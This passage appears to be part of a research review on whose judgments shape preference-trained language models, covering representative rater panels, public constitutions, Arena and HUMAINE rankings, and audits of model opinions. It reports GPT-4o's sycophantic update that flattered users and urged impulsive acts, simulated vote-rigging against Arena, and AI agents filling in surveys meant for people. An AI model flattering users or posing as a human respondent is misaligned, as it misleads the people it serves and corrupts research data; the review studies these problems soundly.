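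Sana and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on feedback from the panel, the weighted pool, the full unweighted pool and PRISM's census-matched US sample. They scored the models against 75 principles that an earlier project collected from about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle. It ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers presented in random order.

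The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat the full-pool model in 52.0%, where 50% would mean no difference. The paper concludes that choosing a representative group of raters produces models that better reflect the public's values.

The gap between 61.8% and 52.0% is a reason to doubt this explanation. The weighted version has the same target as the panels do on average, so both represent the US public equally well by the researchers' definition. If representativeness were the main cause, the two models should have done about equally well. Most of the panel's lead must come from something else, such as the luck of that one draw or the way the model learned from a smaller dataset.

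The amount of data is a strong candidate explanation. Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so training went through the small datasets many more times. The last column of the table shows, for each model, the average number of its four rivals that GPT-5.2 ranked below it.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Uses of each pair | Rivals ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
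| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | none | none | none | 1.49 |

The fewer pairs a model was trained on, the better it did. Repetition might help because the researchers started from a version of Llama not yet trained to hold a conversation. Going over the same pairs 20 times may have taught it more about answering like an assistant, regardless of who the raters were.

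Training had changed the panel and US models more than the others, so Sana and colleagues retrained both with fewer steps, until the parameters of all the models had moved about equally far. The models still ranked in the same order, which makes it less likely that the panel model ranked first only because it changed more. But the shorter training still used each of the panel's pairs about 12 times. Sana and colleagues did not report training on 145 PRISM raters drawn purely at random, which would separate the effect of a small pool from the effect of a representative one, or drawing several panels, which would show how much the result depends on luck.

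The panel matched Americans by religion, age and the other traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and another 27 were in the UK. It still beat PRISM's sample of Americans in 57.6% of comparisons. The panel's resemblance to the US public can't easily explain this result, although the panel did match that public on several traits that PRISM's US sample did not, including education and religion.

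The principles used for scoring also came from Americans. They are suitable for testing whether a model follows American values, but not whether people elsewhere would prefer the panel's model. Even as a test of American values, they are imperfect, because many describe qualities that almost everyone wants, such as clarity. A model can score well on these by writing better, without reflecting anyone's values more closely.

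An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, did all the scoring. Its five rankings of the same answers were usually similar, but nobody checked whether people would rank the answers the same way.

The weighted version gives a fairer estimate of the effect of representativeness, because it trained on the same data as the full-pool model for the same number of steps. Its advantage of two percentage points is small but probably not due to chance in the scoring, since the 95% interval for its win rate is 50.6% to 53.4%. The advantage may not come from demographics, though, because the weighted version also gave every rater equal influence before applying the weights, while ordinary training gave more influence to raters who supplied more pairs. Training a model with equal influence for every rater but no demographic weights would show how much each change contributed.

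The ranking was the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The weighted version's lead over the full pool grew with model size, from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.045 at 3 billion and 0.076 at 8 billion, on the scale in the table's last column. If that trend continues, representativeness could matter more in the far larger models that developers deploy, but three sizes are too few to tell.

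### Principles written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that produced the 75 principles. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares replies according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains on those judgments. Changing who writes the principles is therefore another way to change whose judgment counts, though the writers never rate a reply.

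The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a trial run. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that this kind of training could not teach.

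To choose among the statements, the researchers used an algorithm that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81, while one with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement that divided the two groups had little chance of being selected.

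*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose govern the model. The multiplication protects a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a separate group. There were only two groups, so many smaller minorities were presumably inside one or the other.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for Claude. Everything else was the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness, so this comparison is cleaner than the one Sana and colleagues made with their panel. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

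The models were about equally capable. The public's model got 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the company's got 72.4% and 85.2%. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine areas, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Neither model leaned further towards liberals or conservatives than the other. But the public's model matched the opinions of every political group less closely, by two or three percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

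Paid raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The difference in harmlessness was barely significant and equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

Individual answers differed more than these scores suggest. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public's model argued against it, and the company's model declined to discuss the question. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice any.

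Some of the differences may come from how the constitutions were written rather than who wrote them. Anthropic's version used the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public's version. A company that wrote a positively worded list without repetition might get a model similar to the public's. The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

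The researchers kept only statements that both groups supported, which also limited how different the public's model could be. This left out the questions on which the choice of participants would probably matter most. A different sample of 1,000 Americans would probably have approved much the same list.

### One country's ratings

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on the PRISM ratings of one country at a time: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It tested each model on raters from the same country whose ratings were not in its training data. On average, a general-purpose reward model predicted 58.6% of these raters' choices before this training and 62.1% after it.

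Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% for Mexico, hardly changed for Australia and fell from 64.1% to 61.8% for South Africa. The experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from learning each country's preferences. PRISM's raters, conversations and models differ from those behind the general reward model, so training on any PRISM ratings might have improved accuracy. The researchers could have checked this by testing how well the model trained on Canadian ratings predicts Mexican raters' choices, but they report no such comparison.

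Another of their tests suggests that national taste is hard to learn from these data. They trained only on pairs where a country's raters had disagreed with the general reward model, where any distinctive national taste should show up. Accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The published averages imply that the new model reversed the general model's choices roughly 60 to 65% of the time, whether or not the country's raters had disagreed with them. Many of the raters' disagreements with the general model probably came from individual taste or careless rating.

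Models learn national differences more easily when the data concentrate on values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys of people's values. The researchers used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs based on 100 people in each of 20 countries. In a test on five of these countries, a simple program identified a person's country 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% by chance.

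The researchers then trained separate copies of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the copies' answers to 900 dilemmas with each country's scores on GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values that surveyed middle managers. Training on a country's own pairs reduced the model's average error against that country's scores by up to 27.7% relative to the alternatives. These included a model trained on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues built.

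The researchers also showed 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan replies from two models and asked which was more typical of values in their country. People tended to choose the model trained on their country's pairs. But the researchers used 36 prompts on which the automated scores had differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary conversations.

*PLURAL* shows that a model can take on a country's values, but it doesn't compare raters from one country with raters from several. No one rated its replies for training. Its pairs were about moral and social dilemmas, while Community Alignment records what people wanted from an everyday chatbot, so the advantage could come from the subject matter as much as from the countries. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) is less relevant to this question, because the models it tests learned from text written by one social group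 rather than from that group's ratings.

Real ratings collected from several countries may not represent the people who live there. *CARE* (2025) used native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to create preference data about their cultures. All were international college students except five Japanese workers who had lived abroad. If a model trained on their ratings differed from one trained on Americans' ratings, part of the difference could reflect the tastes of students who study abroad.

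None of these experiments compares a model trained on one country's ratings with a copy trained on an equal number of ratings of the same replies from several countries. Community Alignment would allow such a test, because its raters often judged replies to the same prompts. A researcher would have to use only the prompts that raters in several countries had judged.

### Experts against crowdworkers

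A search found no published experiments that train the same model separately on experts' ratings and on crowdworkers' ratings. Companies that have switched to specialist raters may have run such tests privately. The public evidence that experts' ratings produce a different model is indirect and comes from comparing the ratings themselves.

MultiPref contains the data for a first test, since two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair of responses. A researcher could train four copies of a model, each on a different one of the four judgments of each pair. The difference between the two crowdworker copies would show how much models vary when the type of rater stays the same. If an expert copy and a crowdworker copy differed by no more than that, hiring experts of this kind would have made no detectable difference. The test could still miss what practising doctors or lawyers would add,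 since MultiPref's experts were online workers. It would also need prompts on which expertise matters, because an average over everyday requests could hide a large improvement in medical or legal answers.

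## Feedback from volunteers and users compared with sampled raters

Developers can collect free ratings from people who already use their products. These ratings concern real conversations, but they come only from users who choose to give them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings a bigger role in training ChatGPT, and it withdrew the resulting model within days.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

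OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for being correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

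Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version, and their clicks, choices between replies and usage suggested that they liked it. But some of OpenAI's own expert testers, experienced designers who know its guidelines well, said the model "felt" slightly off. They talked about tone and style but did not name sycophancy, which none of the company's standard pre-release tests measured. OpenAI went ahead with the release based on the users' feedback and later called this the wrong decision.

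By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI had watched over the weekend, helped to reveal the problem, although users' clicks had probably contributed to it.

The episode is good evidence that two pools can judge the same model differently, and that the choice between them can determine which model millions of people use. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on the thumbs reward, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. It did not report retraining the model with every change except the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward mattered.

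Even if the clicks were the whole cause, the problem may have been when and how users were asked rather than which users responded. A paid rater usually follows instructions and compares two replies to a stranger's prompt, while a ChatGPT user judges one reply about their own life without instructions. A tired user who asks about their symptoms might well reward a promise of perfect health, but a stranger would have less reason to. A random sample of users might therefore have rewarded flattery too if asked at the same moment, and asking the original users a month later could have made more difference than asking different ones.

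OpenAI's remedies partly reflect this. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and would block a release over concerns like the testers', even when user tests looked good. Blocking releases on that basis would let a few experts overrule a much larger pool of users. OpenAI also planned an extra testing phase for users who want to give feedback, who would be another self-selected pool.

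### A vote open to anyone

Outside the companies, the best-known source of volunteers' judgments is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better one before the site names the models. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula developers use to train reward models.

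Arena, a platform for evaluating AI models, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the company is now valued at $3.1 billion and, by its own count, has tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena sells developers detailed analyses based on users' feedback. Its rules, published as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and receive conversation data to improve them. Visitors' preferences can therefore influence a model before its release as well as its later ranking.

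Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example. In April 2025, Meta entered a version that ranked second on Arena's leaderboard. Arena later said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had done well in the voting, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release.

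It is hard to say whose preferences Meta was optimising for. Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Earlier volunteer projects had very lopsided demographics. OpenAssistant, a 2023 project that built an open dataset of chatbot conversations and ratings, attracted more than 13,500 volunteers from around the world. Its organisers reported that 89% of contributors were men and that the median age was 26.

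### HUMAINE's recruited raters

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present HUMAINE, an alternative to the open vote. They recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so their employer benefits if recruited samples look better than open voting, while Arena benefits if open voting looks better.

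The researchers reserved places for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed models side by side. Participants named an overall winner, or a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities. This produced 119,890 judgments. Because a young Hispanic Democrat's choice might reflect age, ethnicity or politics, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of these traits and to weight the results to match the census.

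Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older people.

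Some of this movement must be noise, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a tiny change could move one several places. But noise should affect all three traits to a similar degree, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference in taste. When Prolific announced the first results in *HUMAINE* (2025), it said the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. That seems to understate the differences in the later results, in which young Americans alone would have picked a different winner.

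The differences may also depend on which models are compared, since every group may prefer a model that is clearly better than the others. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports that Google's Gemini 3 performed consistently well across all 22 groups in a later round.

### Where the two rankings part

Petrova and colleagues do not compare their ranking with Arena's, but press reports from around the time of HUMAINE's first results allow a rough comparison. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* gives Arena's order as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* reports that HUMAINE placed ChatGPT eighth of 27 models.

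| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone who visits the site | Prolific members in the UK and US, with places reserved for 22 groups |
| Payment | None | £9 an hour |
| Limit on votes | None | One task per group a person belongs to, in each round |
| What the scores adjust for | Length and style of replies | Makeup of the population |
| First place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
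| ChatGPT's place | Fourth | Eighth |

The two pools ranked the same model first but differed on the models below it. In the 2026 paper, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came second, with models from Mistral and xAI close behind, while Claude models came second and third on Arena.

We can't tell how much of this comes from who voted, because the two projects tested different models and HUMAINE required longer conversations. Arena also adjusts for style, deliberately removing some of what voters liked. An excess of young voters on Arena would not explain the gap by itself, since Magistral, the favourite of young Americans in HUMAINE, was not in Arena's top four. A better test would collect both kinds of votes on the same models in the same month and score them the same way.

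Neither vote measures safety well. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Most of their conversations were requests for information, and people chatting about cooking or sport have little chance to notice that a model is unsafe. A developer that needs safety ratings has to choose the prompts deliberately, whether it uses volunteers or sampled raters.

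### How few votes can move a model

People who want a particular result can also manipulate an open vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated Arena using past votes and estimated that about 700 dishonest votes would lift the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 would lift the fifth-placed model to first. The attack relied on identifying which model had written a reply, which was possible with more than 95% accuracy.

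A second simulation, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), started with about 1.7 million real votes. A more efficient strategy raised a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Because Arena calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also affect the score of the model an attacker wants to promote.

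A few hundred votes can be enough to change a model's rank. If a model has won half of 20,000 honest votes, adding 700 votes that all favour it raises its win rate to 51.7%. That would not close a ten-point gap, but leading models are often much closer than that. In Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers, the smallest gap between neighbouring models was 0.8 points.

Both studies were simulations. When the first appeared, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the real ranking. An attacker would also need far more conversations than votes, because most pairs do not include the target model. Limits on use therefore make the attack harder.

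A milder form of capture can happen without dishonesty. Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, so a few hundred enthusiasts with similar tastes could outweigh many occasional visitors, as five contractors did in WebGPT's data. Meng's formula for self-selected samples implies that more visitors would not correct this if the same kind of person kept voting more. An outsider would find it harder to flood HUMAINE, which offers each member only a limited number of tasks.

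### What Arena has changed

Arena has since added several defences, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025, it strengthened a filter that limits how often the same prompt can count. This filter removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter, which removes less than 4%, catches conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is replying. In September 2025, Arena began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It had also been adding login and a test to screen out bots, according to the first of the two simulation studies.

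These measures make manipulation harder, but they don't make the remaining voters representative. The filter for unusual voters could even disadvantage minorities. Arena says the filter removes people who vote arbitrarily, but a statistical test might not distinguish them from people with uncommon but consistent tastes. The changelog doesn't include the number of people removed or any information on whether they have something in common.

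In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two unnamed models, and in May it began counting these votes. They come from a somewhat different pool of people, who came to use a model rather than to vote. Their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena found that these voters tended to favour the model on the left, and also models from the same maker as the one they had used earlier in the conversation. It now corrects for both.

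Arena expected models' scores to shift only slightly as it added these votes, so this change in who voted may have mattered little. But the new voters were still visitors to the same site, and the votes don't include the views of visitors who skipped voting.

The company has also begun to rely less on votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses behavior such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again. This includes users who would never vote, but still misses everyone who doesn't visit Arena.

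### Whether paid samples are sounder

HUMAINE's participants are self-selected too, because they chose to join Prolific and then chose this study over others, even though the researchers controlled how many came from each group. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal questions, recruited about 500 people through Prolific and found them more educated and more liberal than the public. HUMAINE's weighting includes political affiliation, so it should correct for the political difference, but it does not include education. PRISM's raters also came through Prolific, so agreement between PRISM and HUMAINE would not rule out a bias that members of the platform share.

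The main advantage of a paid sample is that the researchers know something about each person. If they have too few people over 55, they can recruit more or give those people's ratings extra weight. Arena can't do this for visitors whose age it doesn't know. HUMAINE could find the difference between age groups only because it had recorded everyone's age.

Paying people by the task also rewards them for finishing quickly, which is less of a problem in an open vote. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major platform admitted using language models to answer open-ended survey questions. The AI-written answers were more alike than the human ones. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes AI-generated answers in two surveys run on Prolific.

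AI agents, which can operate a web browser by themselves, can complete a whole survey. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran agents on short surveys 270 times. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 of its attempts because the consent form asked for real people's answers. In 7 of 30 attempts, Perplexity's agent completed a survey that asked people not to use language models, though each time it ticked the option saying it could not guarantee that it would not use AI.

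Better checks catch most agents but not all. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific's participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. If agents made up 5% of those starting a study, this check would reduce their share to about 1%. But such figures become outdated quickly. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) compared 3,242 Prolific participants with 360 runs of nine agents, and its title indicates that its researchers think the problem is getting harder to control.

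Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a paper that calls language models a potential existential threat to online survey research. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes that few submissions involve AI and that a small number of participants account for most of those that do. It also reports that researchers routinely approve and pay for these submissions. If that paper is right, removing a few accounts would solve most of the problem and would be much easier than correcting a bias spread through the whole pool.

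Even a small share of agents could skew ratings if they all lean the same way. Suppose people are evenly split between two replies, X and Y, and 5% of the ratings come from agents that always choose X. X then wins 52.5% of the time, the same false majority as in the earlier example of a million volunteers, and training would enlarge it. HUMAINE's automatic monitor would probably have missed such agents. It looked for one-word messages, repetition, sudden changes of topic and attempts to game the system, and a language model can easily hold a conversation without any of these.

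## Whether a finished model's opinions can be traced to its raters

Outsiders can rarely see a developer's ratings, so researchers have tried to work backwards from the finished model, comparing its answers with opinion polls to see which groups of people it resembles.

### Putting opinion polls to models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults and put them to nine models from the developers OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and treated these probabilities as a spread of opinion. They compared this spread with the spread among all the people polled and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

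The score is lower the further the model's answers would have to move to match the spread of a group's answers. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", numbered 1 to 4. If everyone in the group picks 1 and the model always picks 2, the model's answers have to move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If the model always picks 4, the score is 0.

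The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with models trained further on human feedback. The table shows one OpenAI model of each kind.

| Group | Base model (davinci) | Feedback-trained model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
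| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group less well, but the drop was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. Its scores fell partly because it usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while Democrats disagree with one another. Training that exaggerates majority opinions would have this effect.

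Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched those of liberal, educated and well-off people, groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT. But they could not conclude that their method can reveal who a model's raters were, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's products are not public.

The resemblance is also loose, since most of the raters OpenAI surveyed were not American and the survey did not ask about politics or income. Age is also weak evidence of the raters' influence. None of the surveyed raters was 65 or older, and OpenAI's models matched that age group poorly, but the base models did too, before any rater had judged their replies. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so training on feedback does not always produce the shift seen in OpenAI's models.

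### What later audits find

Newer models still lean left by American standards. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Röttger and colleagues had models write about debated issues and found the models much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models often take fairly neutral political positions, while models trained to follow instructions lean further left on economics and culture.

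What counts as left depends on the country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), an audit of six widely used chatbots during the 2026 Swedish election, notes that Sweden is generally further left than the US on issues such as taxes and welfare. A chatbot whose opinions resemble those of US Democrats could therefore be near the centre in Sweden.

Reward models should reflect raters' opinions better, because developers train them to predict raters' choices. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 of the Pew questions and converted their scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions. The models' opinions were closest to those of people who chose "other" as their political party, people with incomes under $30,000, people with little formal education and Southerners. They were furthest from those of Hindus, Buddhists and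 the very liberal, followed by Orthodox Christians, atheists and the very conservative.

This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's feedback-trained models. Both results can be right, because different people supplied the ratings, but together they are evidence against any general rule that feedback makes models resemble educated liberals.

The method may also favour groups that are internally divided. A reward model that scored every answer the same would match a divided group better than a united one, even though it would have no opinions. This could explain why the very liberal and the very conservative both ranked near the bottom.

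The seven reward models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Three came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so some similarity is unsurprising. But another, Starling, learned from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's, so models can rank the groups similarly without sharing a pool of human raters.

Elle also tested whether prompting could change whose opinions the reward models matched. She tried describing a person from a target group, telling the model to answer as a member of that group, and adding a survey question that the person had already answered. None reliably helped, and most models matched a group better without them. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

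### The text a model learns from first

A model's opinions could also come from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about one pretraining document in twenty leaned left or right, but there were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

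The researchers could also examine the data from later training for one family, OLMo 3. The ratio was 6.3 to one in the example replies the model learned to imitate and 4.5 to one in the preference pairs.

They then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. They grouped the statements into eight issues, such as migration and welfare, compared each model's stance with that of its training data, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Even before the later training began, the OLMo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as the finished model.

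The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on eight issues. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would correlate strongly even with another model's pretraining data. Base models also answer such questions inconsistently, which may be why some studies find them neutral and this one finds they lean left.

Research on other biases also suggests that much of a model's outlook forms before raters are involved. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that later training only modestly changed the strength of stereotypes in three model families. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), later training had a larger effect. The measured share of bias was 35.8% after training on example replies, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. That final stage used no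 new judgments from raters.

### The same ratings on different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the base model from that of the ratings. It begins with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference pairs. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

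The difference was part of a wider pattern across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", more highly.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs.

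This is strong evidence that two reward models can have different values even when their raters are the same. Someone who polled the Gemma and Llama versions might conclude that one developer had hired more sociable people, even though both models were trained on the same choices. A developer with only a few tens of thousands of judgments should expect the base model to affect the reward model's values.

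The result is limited because the main tests used one-word answers and the researchers' own reward models were small. They also started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so those companies' raters could have contributed to the gap. But the versions with only pretraining differed in the same way, so pretraining is the more likely source.

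Training on ratings may also leave some biases largely unchanged. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave models the same message in African American English and in standard American English, then measured which personality traits the models associated with each speaker. Llama 3 and Mistral started with different patterns, and both largely kept them after training on Anthropic's preference data. Other training methods and two other preference datasets made little difference to Llama 3.

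The models' attitudes changed more when the prompt named a racial group directly. An audit that uses direct questions about race could therefore find an effect of the ratings that a dialect-based test would miss.

### Training only on truth

Political opinions can also appear in a reward model even when nobody has rated its training data by personal preference. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of the base model Pythia. They tested the trained models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

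In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

The researchers tested two possible causes of the left lean. Before training, they removed political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also trained a simple model using only short sequences of words, to see whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style. A shared style could explain the lean for one dataset, which contained basic facts that language models had written, but not for the other three.

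The results don't establish that the truth favours the left. The reward models' left lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation they preferred right-leaning statements. Many political statements also express values, which facts can't settle. GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair and may have made the left-leaning one more convincing.

Pretraining may also contribute to the lean. Pythia was pretrained on the Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training a reward model to prefer true statements might lead it to prefer anything that resembles the more reliable text in the Pile. Researchers could test this by training on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled. If the lean remained, the truth of the statements would not be the cause.

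### Countries and company rules

Training can move a model towards one country's opinions even when the ratings come from another model. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models' answers at different stages of training with people's answers to 245 survey questions in seven countries. All four finished chat models had moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The gap between Meta's Llama 2's agreement with Americans and with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

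Three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's ratings, so American raters may not be the source of their opinions. Those ratings may reflect the preferences of OpenAI's own raters, but they could equally reflect GPT-4's pretraining or OpenAI's rules.

Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ratings of them in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet the language model trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers suggest that the questions were too unlike the training prompts for the reward model to have any influence. A finished model's opinions about countries may therefore be weak evidence of the ratings, even when the reward model scores some countries well above others.

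Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a larger effect from later training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked seven base models and the chat version of each which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the chat version favoured it at odds of about 18 to one.

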